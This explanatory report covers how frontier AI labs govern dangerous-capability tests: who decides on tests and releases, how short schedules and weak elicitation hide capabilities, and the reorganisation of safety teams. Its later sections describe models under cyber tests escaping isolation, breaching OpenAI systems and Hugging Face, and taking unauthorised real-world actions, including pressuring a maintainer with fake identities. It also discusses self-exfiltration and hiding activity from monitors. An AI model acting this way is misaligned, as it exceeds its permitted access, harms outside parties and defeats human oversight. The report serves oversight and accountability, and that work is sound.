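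The Trust has gained the most formal power in 2026. Its members hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors, according to Anthropic (2026). In July, the company announced that the Trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Under the February version of the policy, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust when choosing outside reviewers for a Risk Report. Anthropic had to commission a review only if the report covered a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated research, and redactions left the public unable to judge the conclusions.

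On April 29, 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The Trust can request a review of all or part of a report, regardless of the model's level or how much the company has published, and can choose whether the review is public or private. Anthropic also promised the Trust regular briefings on capability evaluations, model training and safeguards.

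The reviewers must know how dangerous-capability evaluations can mislead. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic must show them everything in the sections they review, except what it has to redact for legal reasons. The company asks them to comment within 30 days on whether the report contains enough information, how rigorous its reasoning is and where they disagree with it. In a public review, they can publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information.

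This could give reviewers more freedom than some other arrangements have. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of their review for METR, although it made no redactions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the Trust did not request a review of the August 2026 risk report and should request one next time.

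The Trust still cannot order a test. It can ask reviewers to examine Anthropic's evidence on self-exfiltration, and they can recommend a better experiment, but the policy does not oblige the company to run it. The reviewers also comment on a report that the executives have already approved. Anthropic hopes to move towards finishing external reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, but has not promised to. The Trust can also elect some of Anthropic's directors, a power the company gave it in 2023. It could choose people who care about testing, though this would be a slow way to get a particular test done.

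### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three companies described their decision-makers more briefly in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind requires a corporate governance body to approve a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before the general release of a model that has reached one of its thresholds. The February 2025 version of the framework named Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples of such bodies. Because the requirement applies to models that have reached a threshold, the people who run and interpret the earlier tests strongly influence whether a council has to review a safety case.

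At Meta, research and product teams review the risk that remains after safeguards, with help from other specialists where needed. A leadership team can then ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release. xAI planned to give each major danger, such as loss of control, a "risk owner" responsible for reducing it. An employee with an idea for a test would know whom to approach, but xAI's framework did not set up a body to hear an appeal if the risk owner said no.

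| Company | Who judges the results | Who can overrule that judgement under the framework | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee, and above them the board | Leadership receives the recommendations; the board's committee can require reports; employees can request a summary |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | Board, Trust and at least 200 employees receive the full report |
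| Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body, for models that reach a threshold | Nobody named | Government authorities, in some cases of serious unmitigated risk |
| Meta | A leadership team | Nobody named | No specific rule |
| xAI | No deciding body named | Nobody named | Authorities, in an emergency |

A company's board can usually overrule or dismiss its chief executive, whether or not the safety framework mentions this power. The frameworks matter because they determine what directors routinely learn, and directors rarely intervene in a decision they have not heard about. None of the five frameworks gives anyone the authority to cancel a dangerous-capability test.

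### A veto over release is different from a veto over testing

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Using the power to pause a release can give evaluators more time, but it does not determine what they test for. Anthropic could hold a model back for months without anyone checking whether it can copy its own weights off the company's servers.

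A company can also refuse a test and still release the model. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. This did not necessarily break the company's policy, which calls for outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The policy does not specify who decides what is appropriate, or whether the board or the Trust must be told about a refusal.

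A refusal inside a company may be harder to see. Suppose a security engineer at OpenAI proposes a realistic test of self-exfiltration and a manager turns it down. The Safety Advisory Group could still request the test as a deep dive if it heard the engineer's argument and considered the test relevant to cybersecurity. Otherwise, the Capabilities Report would contain results only from the tests that ran. The board can reverse a decision, but the manager's refusal might never reach it as a decision. The Safety and Security Committee would have to think to ask which tests the company had rejected.

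At Anthropic, the same engineer would have a somewhat better route, because the objection could reach people who do not work for the chief executive. The company asks for internal feedback on "analytical gaps" in a draft Risk Report, so the engineer could write that the evidence on self-exfiltration is too weak. The executives must pass this feedback to the board and the Trust along with the approved report. The Trust could then request an external review of that section. The engineer would have to be persistent and the trustees attentive, and the model might already be in use by the time a reviewer agreed.

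More power over release would not solve this problem. In its analysis of Anthropic's policy, GovAI suggested that the company could require board approval to deploy any model above a certain level of capability. That would make executives more accountable for dangerous models they know about, but someone has to measure the capability first, and a model that scores low on an easy test would never reach the board. The mandatory external review of "highly capable" models has the same weakness, because it applies only after Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research.

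Managers must be able to refuse tests, because researchers have more ideas than a company can fund, some experiments are dangerous, and many would add little to what evaluators already know. A modest rule would require the manager to record the reason whenever an evaluation team formally proposes a test for a recognised danger and the company drops it. The board's safety committee, or the Trust at Anthropic, could receive these records before each major release. Directors would not have to judge every proposal, but they could notice if the company kept postponing the same one.

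### The case for internal auditors

Banks and many other companies use a model called the "three lines of defence" to prevent managers from being the only judges of their own risks. The people who run an activity are responsible for its risks. Risk and compliance specialists advise them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board rather than management.

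Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, applied this model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). Schuett argued that it could reveal risks that no team was covering and help boards oversee executives. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, also by Schuett, argues that internal auditors could find practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett accepted that internal audit might not be enough, but called it an obvious first step because many other industries already use it.

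OpenAI and Anthropic have parts of this structure. Evaluators at both companies run the tests, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can challenge them. Anthropic also has a compliance team, and *Voluntary Commitments* reports that the company has obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, though a certified management system can still leave out an important test. Neither company's framework provides for internal auditors who report to the board on the choice of tests. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed its main procedures, but this review does not cover whether the results were good.

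Anthropic's written policy now also makes internal challenge less clearly separate. In February 2026, it required "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each Risk Report. The current version requires only that the company ask for comprehensive internal feedback. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude is the family of models being assessed, so it cannot provide the independence that Schuett has in mind, though it may well find errors that people miss.

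The main objection to auditors is that people outside the research teams do not know enough to choose good tests. Testing self-exfiltration properly requires knowing how the company stores its weights, what access the model has and which tools would bring out its full ability. This knowledge goes out of date quickly. Auditors who lack it may focus on what they can easily check, such as whether a test took place on time, and researchers may respond by running punctual but shallow tests. Anthropic similarly found that its own requirement to test every three months led teams to evaluate often when they could have been improving their methods, and it extended the interval to six months.

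Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy gives some idea of what a non-specialist could find. The company listed four shortfalls. It finished one round of evaluations three days late. It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy, which one reading of the rules required. In one domain, it did not design its evaluations to show the sixfold safety margin the policy called for. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation techniques. Any competent auditor could have found the first two shortfalls by checking the dates and tasks against the policy. The missing techniques mattered more, and finding them took technical knowledge.

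The objection is right about auditors with no technical training, but people outside the team that ran the tests can have the knowledge. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic described how its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR each reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Both saw evidence that the report left out. They agreed with its conclusion about the level of risk but questioned some of the arguments and evidence, and the exercise led Anthropic to revise its threat models substantially. Since threat models determine what evaluators look for, the reviewers probably influenced later tests.

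Finding some important faults also requires different expertise from the research team's. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One reason was that the company relied on a survey about how people used its model, and METR found problems with the survey's sample size and with the detail and framing of its questions. A statistician who had never trained a language model could have raised most of these points.

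Access matters as much as expertise. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review of the August report only on its internal version, and called the review "relatively lightweight". A permanent audit team could look at emails, budgets and abandoned plans as well as finished reports. Outsiders may get closer to this as companies admit embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with them. An internal team would still have an advantage if it reported to the board and had a right to see the records, because management could not end its access by letting a contract expire.

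The objection that auditors know too little is strongest if they have to choose the tests. They could instead check how other people chose them, and hire specialists to judge whether a test was too easy. They would probably still miss a danger that no researcher had thought of. But an auditor would not need to know how to build a replica of OpenAI's servers to find out that an engineer had proposed one, that a manager had rejected it, and that nobody had told the board.

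## How a test can be weakened through time, money and staff

If a manager rejects a test, an auditor could find that decision. It is harder to notice that a test run before the launch found nothing because the people running it had too little time, computing power or expertise. The company can then report truthfully that it tested for the dangerous capability and that the model did not show it in testing.

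### How the number of attempts changes the result

Suppose a model can copy its weights out of a replica of its developer's servers, but succeeds on only 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.98^n. That chance is about 98% with 200 attempts but only 18% with 10, so a team that stops after 10 will probably not find out that the model can do it.

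A success rate of 2% can still matter, because companies run their models many thousands of times. A model that made 1,000 such attempts in real use would succeed about 20 times, and a single escape could be enough to cause serious harm. Ten failures in a row don't rule out a much higher rate either, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten attempts in about 6% of tests.

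The team needs 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of catching the 2% model. It can get them by running the test for longer or by paying for more replicas. If each attempt took six hours, 200 attempts would take 50 days on one replica, or five days on ten. Without refusing any request, a manager who pays for one replica and schedules the launch for next week would limit the team to 28 attempts and a 43% chance of catching the model.

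Poor elicitation can weaken a test more than a short schedule can, because it lowers the success rate on every attempt. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one success.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If a missing tool cuts the model's success rate from 2% to 0.2%, even 200 attempts will probably produce no successes. If a skilled engineer spends two weeks improving the tools and raises the rate to 10%, at least one of ten attempts will probably succeed. The engineer's time may therefore be worth more than extra servers to run more attempts.

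The formula also overstates how much a team can learn from repeated attempts, because real attempts are rarely independent. If every attempt fails for the same reason, such as a badly worded instruction, the team learns little more from 200 failures than from 10.

### A model of underinvestment in tests

Bova, Di Stefano and Han apply similar reasoning to a whole programme of tests in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They put dangers on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples, and order the tests by the level of danger each can detect. A function r, called test sensitivity, describes how well the programme detects danger at each level. They estimate a model's danger as the highest level at which any test detects danger, so the estimate is a lower bound.

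Once a model has passed a threshold, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is

exp(−∫ r(u) du),

where u runs from the threshold to the model's true level. The integral adds up all the sensitivity in between. The example of repeated attempts has the same form, since 0.98^n equals exp(−0.0202n). In both cases, each additional unit of testing cuts the remaining chance of a miss by the same proportion.

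Suppose the threshold is at 5, the model reaches 10, and sensitivity is 0.5 per unit throughout. The total sensitivity between 5 and 10 is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and the chance of a miss is exp(−2.5), or about 8%. If the evaluators lack the resources to build good tests for dangers above 6, and sensitivity there drops to 0.1, the total falls to 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9 and the chance of a miss rises to about 41%.

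A programme with four times the sensitivity below 6 would still miss the crossing only about 9% of the time after the same drop. But this advantage disappears if the company sets its threshold above the point where good testing stops. Bova and colleagues found that both programmes would then miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. A company can therefore have excellent tests for modest dangers and still be likely to miss the point at which its policy requires it to act.

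Even when the tests detect the crossing, they may detect it late. If models become more dangerous by one unit per step of progress, then in the example without a drop, the stronger programme detects the crossing half a step late on average, and the weaker one about one and a half steps late. If each step were a new release, the company might already be selling the dangerous model by then.

Bova and colleagues expect competition to cause this kind of drop. A developer gains users by releasing first, and guesses about rivals' launch dates act as a soft deadline. In their simulation, spending on new tests starts high and then falls as models become more capable and more profitable. At first the estimates of danger become more accurate, because the early money paid for tests of more distant dangers. Then the models become too capable for those tests, and a large error appears just past the threshold.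 By then, the company's record of accurate results makes the new ones look trustworthy.

One recommendation is to divide a fixed budget between tests near models' current level and tests for greater dangers. If evaluators spent everything on the threshold, they would not see models approaching it and might cut the budget when nothing seemed to be happening. A company that started late would have to build the same tests in less time, with less idea of how fast the danger was growing.

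A tight deadline can also affect how people interpret a positive result. Bova and colleagues describe staff who dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal. The staff might run new tests chosen to support it, and this extra testing would make the estimate worse.

The model shows why gaps in testing matter, but it does not measure how often companies miss a threshold. Bova and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration and based their assumption that spending would fall on other theoretical work about technology races. They also assumed that tests never give false positives. When they tried to apply the model to published evaluations, they could not work out how sensitive the real tests were.

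When METR tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, it had far fewer resources than its own example protocol called for. METR expected its results to understate the model's abilities, because its AI agents had limited computing time and its staff had little time to improve their tools. It still learned more from some difficult tasks by giving the model credit for each stage it completed, which is sensible when complete successes are rare.

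### Late, rushed and incomplete tests in 2024 and 2025

The best-documented shortfalls are Anthropic's, because the company published them itself in October 2024. Anthropic said its evaluations were three days late because its teams were improving elicitation, which produced better results. A strict deadline would have made this test worse, so the delay was probably good for safety even though it broke the policy.

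The missing elicitation techniques are harder to excuse. One was best-of-N, which gives a model several attempts and keeps the best. If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, a single attempt will almost always miss the ability, but 50 attempts will reveal it 64% of the time. Leaving out such techniques can only make a model look less capable, which makes a launch easier to justify. Anthropic said it had disclosed the gaps in an internal report and begun to track them systematically.

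Anthropic said it lacked a sixfold safety margin in one domain because its techniques could not yet predict capabilities well enough to establish one with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. More money might not have solved the prediction problem. Anthropic judged the risk from all these shortfalls to be minimal, but it was assessing its own work, and a test with weak elicitation is poor evidence that stronger elicitation would have changed little.

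The evidence about OpenAI from this period comes mostly from current and former employees. The company gave staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, according to people who spoke to Fortune (2024). That is long enough to run thousands of automated questions, but far too short for a study like the eight-week laboratory trial with novices. What the company could learn about biological danger in that time depended heavily on work it had done before the model was ready.

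OpenAI had also pledged 20% of its existing computing resources to "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI much more capable than people, which it hoped to solve within four years (Fortune, 2024). Jan Leike, who led that work with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products".

The pledge would not have directly supported dangerous-capability tests, but it shows two problems with promises of this kind. A fifth of the company's existing computing power becomes a smaller share of the total as the company buys more chips. Outsiders also cannot check whether the company kept its promise unless it publishes both its total computing power and the amount the team received.

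In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups just days to run evaluations. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and found that resources had shrunk as well as time, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The company used to allow months, according to Chivers (2025) in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testing time had fallen from six months for GPT-4 in 2023 to sometimes less than a week. One current tester called the change "reckless", and some researchers said that the company no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

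OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, through automated tools and tests of near-final models. Automation answers part of the complaint, because a team with good software can run 200 attempts overnight where testers once ran 10 by hand. Comparing days with months therefore exaggerates the loss. But software cannot make cells grow faster or give an engineer two weeks to find a better method. Testing a near-final model gives testers more time, but later training could add abilities that nobody tests for.

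The Decoder noted that the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework came out shortly after these reports. The framework's deep dives would address the weakness of automated testing if the company allowed more than a few days for them.

### Testing time in 2026

Schedules seem to have tightened since then. In July 2026, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn", according to Gizmodo. He added that this made safety work harder to coordinate.

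Shorter release cycles do not necessarily mean shorter tests, because evaluators can start while a model is still in training and reuse tools they built for the previous one. Faster releases affect slow studies most. If a company releases a new model every two months, an eight-week trial will end when customers are already replacing the model it tested. The company may still learn something from the trial, but it has to guess how much more the new model can do.

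A short test can still produce an important result. OpenAI based its cybersecurity finding about Astra on expert assessments and on internal evaluations from "the past few days". It announced the finding on August 7, the day after reaching it.

A short test is most likely to miss abilities that a model shows only rarely. A model that succeeds on half its attempts will almost certainly show its ability within 10 tries, while one that succeeds on 2% probably will not. Cutting the time for testing therefore mainly causes a company to miss early warnings, when an ability is new and unreliable. Once the ability is reliable enough to be obvious within days of testing, the company has less time to prepare safeguards.

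Evidence about how much computing power companies use for tests is harder to find. A company could settle much of the argument, without helping anyone build a weapon, by publishing a few numbers for each major evaluation: how many attempts the model had, how much computing power each attempt used, and how many days passed between the evaluators' first access and the decision to launch.

Without such numbers, outsiders depend on employees who are willing to talk, like the eight people who spoke to the Financial Times. Employees may be becoming less willing to do so. In October 2026, OpenAI defended firing safety researchers over an alleged breach of trust. The researchers said their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

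### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety staff. The computer scientist Aleksander Mądry set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to test models for catastrophic risks before release, but the company moved him to another research role the following year (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*). By August 2024, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of very advanced AI were "being increasingly marginalized". That October, OpenAI disbanded another team, AGI Readiness, and moved its staff to other teams.

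In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under a single leader, Mia Glaese. This was the second such merger in less than two years, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, whose work included the preparedness evaluations, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Glaese, according to ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle*. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left that month, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported.

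In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its areas, such as biology and cybersecurity. The company reportedly described this as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that nobody appeared to have lost a job, but no single team now had the whole picture.

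OpenAI denied the report on August 18. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement. All reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety". Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for the outlet's earlier story and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. Constantin added OpenAI's denial to the original article without changing the existing text, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

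In both accounts, specialists are in charge of separate subjects. The accounts differ on whether those specialists still form a team, and outsiders cannot tell from the statements which is right. The spokesperson did not name a new head of preparedness, which may matter more for the quality of the tests. If nobody has replaced Scandinaro, the most junior person responsible for all three subjects is Jain, who also runs the rest of the company's safety systems.

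OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the restructuring as a "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", quoted in Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. There are good reasons for this. A good biology test needs virologists, and a good cybersecurity test needs people who can break into well-defended systems. Specialists who work alongside the developers can also start testing earlier and learn which tools bring out a model's full ability. A separate team might receive the model late and spend the first of its few days learning to use it.

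The Astra finding also counts in OpenAI's favour. It came about a week after the team had supposedly closed, and it led the company to pause some of its own work. Whatever happened to the team, OpenAI could still test for a serious danger and act on the result. But cybersecurity is a Tracked Category with its own leader, tests and written threshold, so it should be among the work that most easily survives the loss of a coordinating team.

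Self-exfiltration would be a harder case, because a model might have to break into a server, hide what it was doing from monitors and keep going for hours without help. A cybersecurity group could measure the first skill and an alignment group the second, and each could reasonably report moderate danger. Nobody would have tested whether the model could do everything in sequence. Bova and colleagues make the same point about their own model, which puts all dangers on one scale. They argue that the greatest risks come from AI agents that combine several dangerous capabilities.

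OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned three leaders, one for each of the framework's Tracked Categories, but nobody for replication or sandbagging, which are Research Categories. Other teams may well cover those, and OpenAI did test Astra for sandbagging. But an engineer who wanted an expensive replica of the company's servers would probably have to ask the cybersecurity leader, who must finish the required tests first, or go directly to Jain.

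A person responsible for all the tests could also compare them. If the cybersecurity group gave a model 200 attempts and the biology group gave it 10, each might think its own method normal. Someone overseeing both would be more likely to notice the difference, and could move staff or computing power to the weaker test. The Safety Advisory Group sees results from every Tracked Category, but it reviews them after the tests have run, when correcting the difference would mean delaying the launch.

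Specialists should probably run the tests, but OpenAI also needs someone with enough time to look across the subjects and enough money to fund a test that fits none of them. Coordinating the tests does not require a separate department, since Jain could do it or appoint someone who can. Under the July structure, however, Jain reports to Glaese, who is also responsible for research and would have to choose between a long test and a new training run if both needed the same chips.

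## Who authorises tests that are themselves dangerous

A dangerous-capability test can be too risky to run even when there is enough time, money and staff for it. Evaluators want to know what a model could do for someone determined to misuse it, so they often have to test it under conditions that a safe product would not allow. They may switch off its refusals, let novices follow its advice in a real laboratory, check its answers against secret information, or have it attack a realistic target. Each of these steps makes the result more informative but would also make an accident more serious.

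Security staff and lawyers sometimes have good reasons to turn a test down, but a manager who would rather not see the result can give the same reasons. The two cases are easier to tell apart when someone outside the company has a say, and who that is depends on the danger.

| Test | What makes it dangerous | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial of biological uplift | Novices learn laboratory skills from a model that answers freely | Ethics board, biosafety committee, the laboratory and the model's developer |
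| Nuclear weapons knowledge | The correct answers are state secrets | The government that holds them |
| Illegal imagery | A model with weak safeguards produces illegal material during the test | Ministers, where the law lets them authorise testers |
| Cyberattack | The model attacks realistic targets without its usual filters | The company's own managers and security staff |

### Biological trials

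The ethics board, the biosafety level 2 laboratory (the second of four levels of containment) and the AI developers could each have stopped Hong and colleagues' virus trial. Only the developers can switch off the safety classifiers on models they host, so they could have stopped the trial by refusing to do so.

These approvals cover different risks. An ethics board mainly protects the participants, by checking that they have consented and are unlikely to get hurt. US federal rules tell such boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of the knowledge a study produces, so a board could approve a trial without asking whether it was wise to teach dozens of people skills an attacker would need. A biosafety committee looks at the materials, equipment and training, and might not ask that question either. Hong and colleagues had national-security advisers who could ask it, but US research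 rules do not generally require a company to consult any.

US rules on research with human participants apply mainly to work that the federal government funds or regulates, so a company that pays for its own trial may need approval from an ethics board only because the laboratory or a journal requires it. The laws on handling the most dangerous pathogens apply regardless of who funds the work.

Written trials need fewer approvals. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some using a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Nobody handled biological material, so a biosafety committee had nothing to inspect. The main hazard was that somebody could leak or steal the finished plans, and a company can decide for itself how to guard those.

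A company that waits until its model is finished to apply for ethics approval can't fairly blame the board for a delay. It could get approval for the laboratory, the tasks and the recruitment months earlier, then ask the board for an amendment when it knows which model it will test. Hong and colleagues also registered their design in advance, which makes it harder to drop a trial quietly if the early results are unwelcome.

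### Nuclear secrets and government partners

US law treats certain information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never seen a government file. A company therefore can't write a good test simply by hiring physicists, because those with a security clearance aren't allowed to share the answers and others may not know whether the model is right. A correct answer from the model could also be information that the company has no right to hold.

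Much of the decision to authorise dangerous tests rests with the government. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, to assess its models' nuclear knowledge. An agency like this can test a model in a secure setting and tell the company only the overall result. But outsiders cannot check the result, and the agency can decline a test without giving reasons.

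OpenAI studies nuclear danger but doesn't routinely test for it, partly because so much of the expertise is classified. That is a sound reason for a company not to test alone, but it wouldn't explain a failure to ask the government for help. OpenAI's directors could ask when the company last requested a government test and what the government replied.

Governments can also restrict who tests a model for reasons unrelated to the danger of the test. Politico reported that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until US authorities had tested them (summarised in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official justified the request by saying "they're American companies".

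### Tests that could be crimes

In the UK, making a sexual image of a child is a crime even if the image is artificial, and the law has had no general exception for people testing AI. Someone who tested whether a model would produce such an image could therefore commit an offence if it did. A developer could test the filters on incoming requests or check the training data, but could not lawfully confirm that the finished model was safe.

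In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse material. The following month, AISI published its own approach to the problem, which involves working with government and outside experts.

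Safety frameworks do not usually list this danger, but the legal solution could work for other dangers. The government would approve particular testers for a particular purpose, so nobody could use the scheme as a general excuse to produce illegal material. Developers could no longer truthfully say that the law prevented the test, which was their best reason for not looking, and any that had not applied for approval would have to explain why. As first proposed, though, the amendment permitted testing without requiring it.

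### OpenAI's decisions before and after the Hugging Face incident

Cyber tests have no equivalent of the ethics board or the nuclear agency. A company needs no permission to let a model attack the company's own servers, and hacking laws become relevant only if the model reaches someone else's. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

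In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cyber tests got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

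OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that staff had several chances to stop the tests earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What staff had found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and there was forbidden internet access | An internal team observed this, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant it was |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to a cyber test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
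| July 5–6 | Someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service | They took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about |
| July 7 | The fixes were in place | They resumed cyber tests |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led to evidence of a link with Hugging Face | They stopped the test and blocked anyone from running it |
| July 23–29 | The main model belonged to a wider family of research models | They shut down the whole family |

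OpenAI had a good reason to run the tests without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, since refusals would have hidden what the models could do. But it also left off its chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI could have kept this monitoring on and still got accurate results, because alerting a person does not make a model less capable.

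OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved the monitoring using what it had learned from the incident. An alert would also have helped only if someone acted on it, and on June 27 staff had an alert and let the test continue.

That decision is easier to understand given that the models were supposed to be hacking something, since suspicious network activity during a hacking test can look like the test working. The greater problem is that the question went no higher than on-call staff. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out who decides on a release, but it has no comparable process for deciding whether to continue a dangerous test. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review of the incident, according to a spokesperson's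 statement reported by Fortune (2026), but that was after the damage had happened.

The restart on July 7 is harder to defend. Staff resumed testing within two days of finding that something had taken control of an internal service. They had repaired the weaknesses they knew about but had not understood why the models were looking for weaknesses outside their task. The next day, the models found another way to reach the internet. In its post on the incident, OpenAI does not identify who approved the restart, but it admits that early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

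The choice of tasks also contributed to the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have had no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with each other during the incident. Evaluators can check that a human expert has solved each task, and tell the model to stop and report if it gets stuck. They can't drop every task that models have failed to solve, because a more capable model might be the first to succeed at one.

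On June 27, the test continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). A serious alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

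OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. It has also strengthened the isolation of its test environments, and says it is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Those rules matter as much as the technology. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require companies to be able to shut down their models, according to an article on the website of Ted Lieu's office, but OpenAI could already have stopped the test on June 27.

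After the July 19 alert, OpenAI took ten days to find and shut down the last version from the model's family. Before starting a test, a company that plans to rely on a shutdown needs an up-to-date list of where each model is running.

Other testers had similar problems that month. Axios reported that Anthropic had found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations. On July 29, OpenAI models under test at Irregular, an outside security firm, reached the public internet because of a configuration error and attacked a real domain that they wrongly treated as part of the test. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI would now assess outside testers' requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a run. These checks are sensible after such an incident, but they give OpenAI more control over how realistic an independent test of its models can be.

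### The UK institute's pause

AISI had its own incident in the same week as Irregular's. Its models did not have to escape, because the institute had given them open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also turned off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

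In the worst case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of its security alert on July 28, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and nobody had set up live monitoring of the runs.

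AISI had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had some warning, because on July 21 it published a post about finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident the same day. Four days was little time to redesign a test, but it was enough to suspend open internet access while AISI reconsidered the risk.

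AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs its tests and their environments. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 1, 2026) reports that the institute made these changes with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and can resume most of its testing. Evaluators must now justify internet access each time instead of having it by default. AISI is also adding checks that each task is solvable, because errors in some instructions had led models to treat going beyond the task as the only way to succeed.

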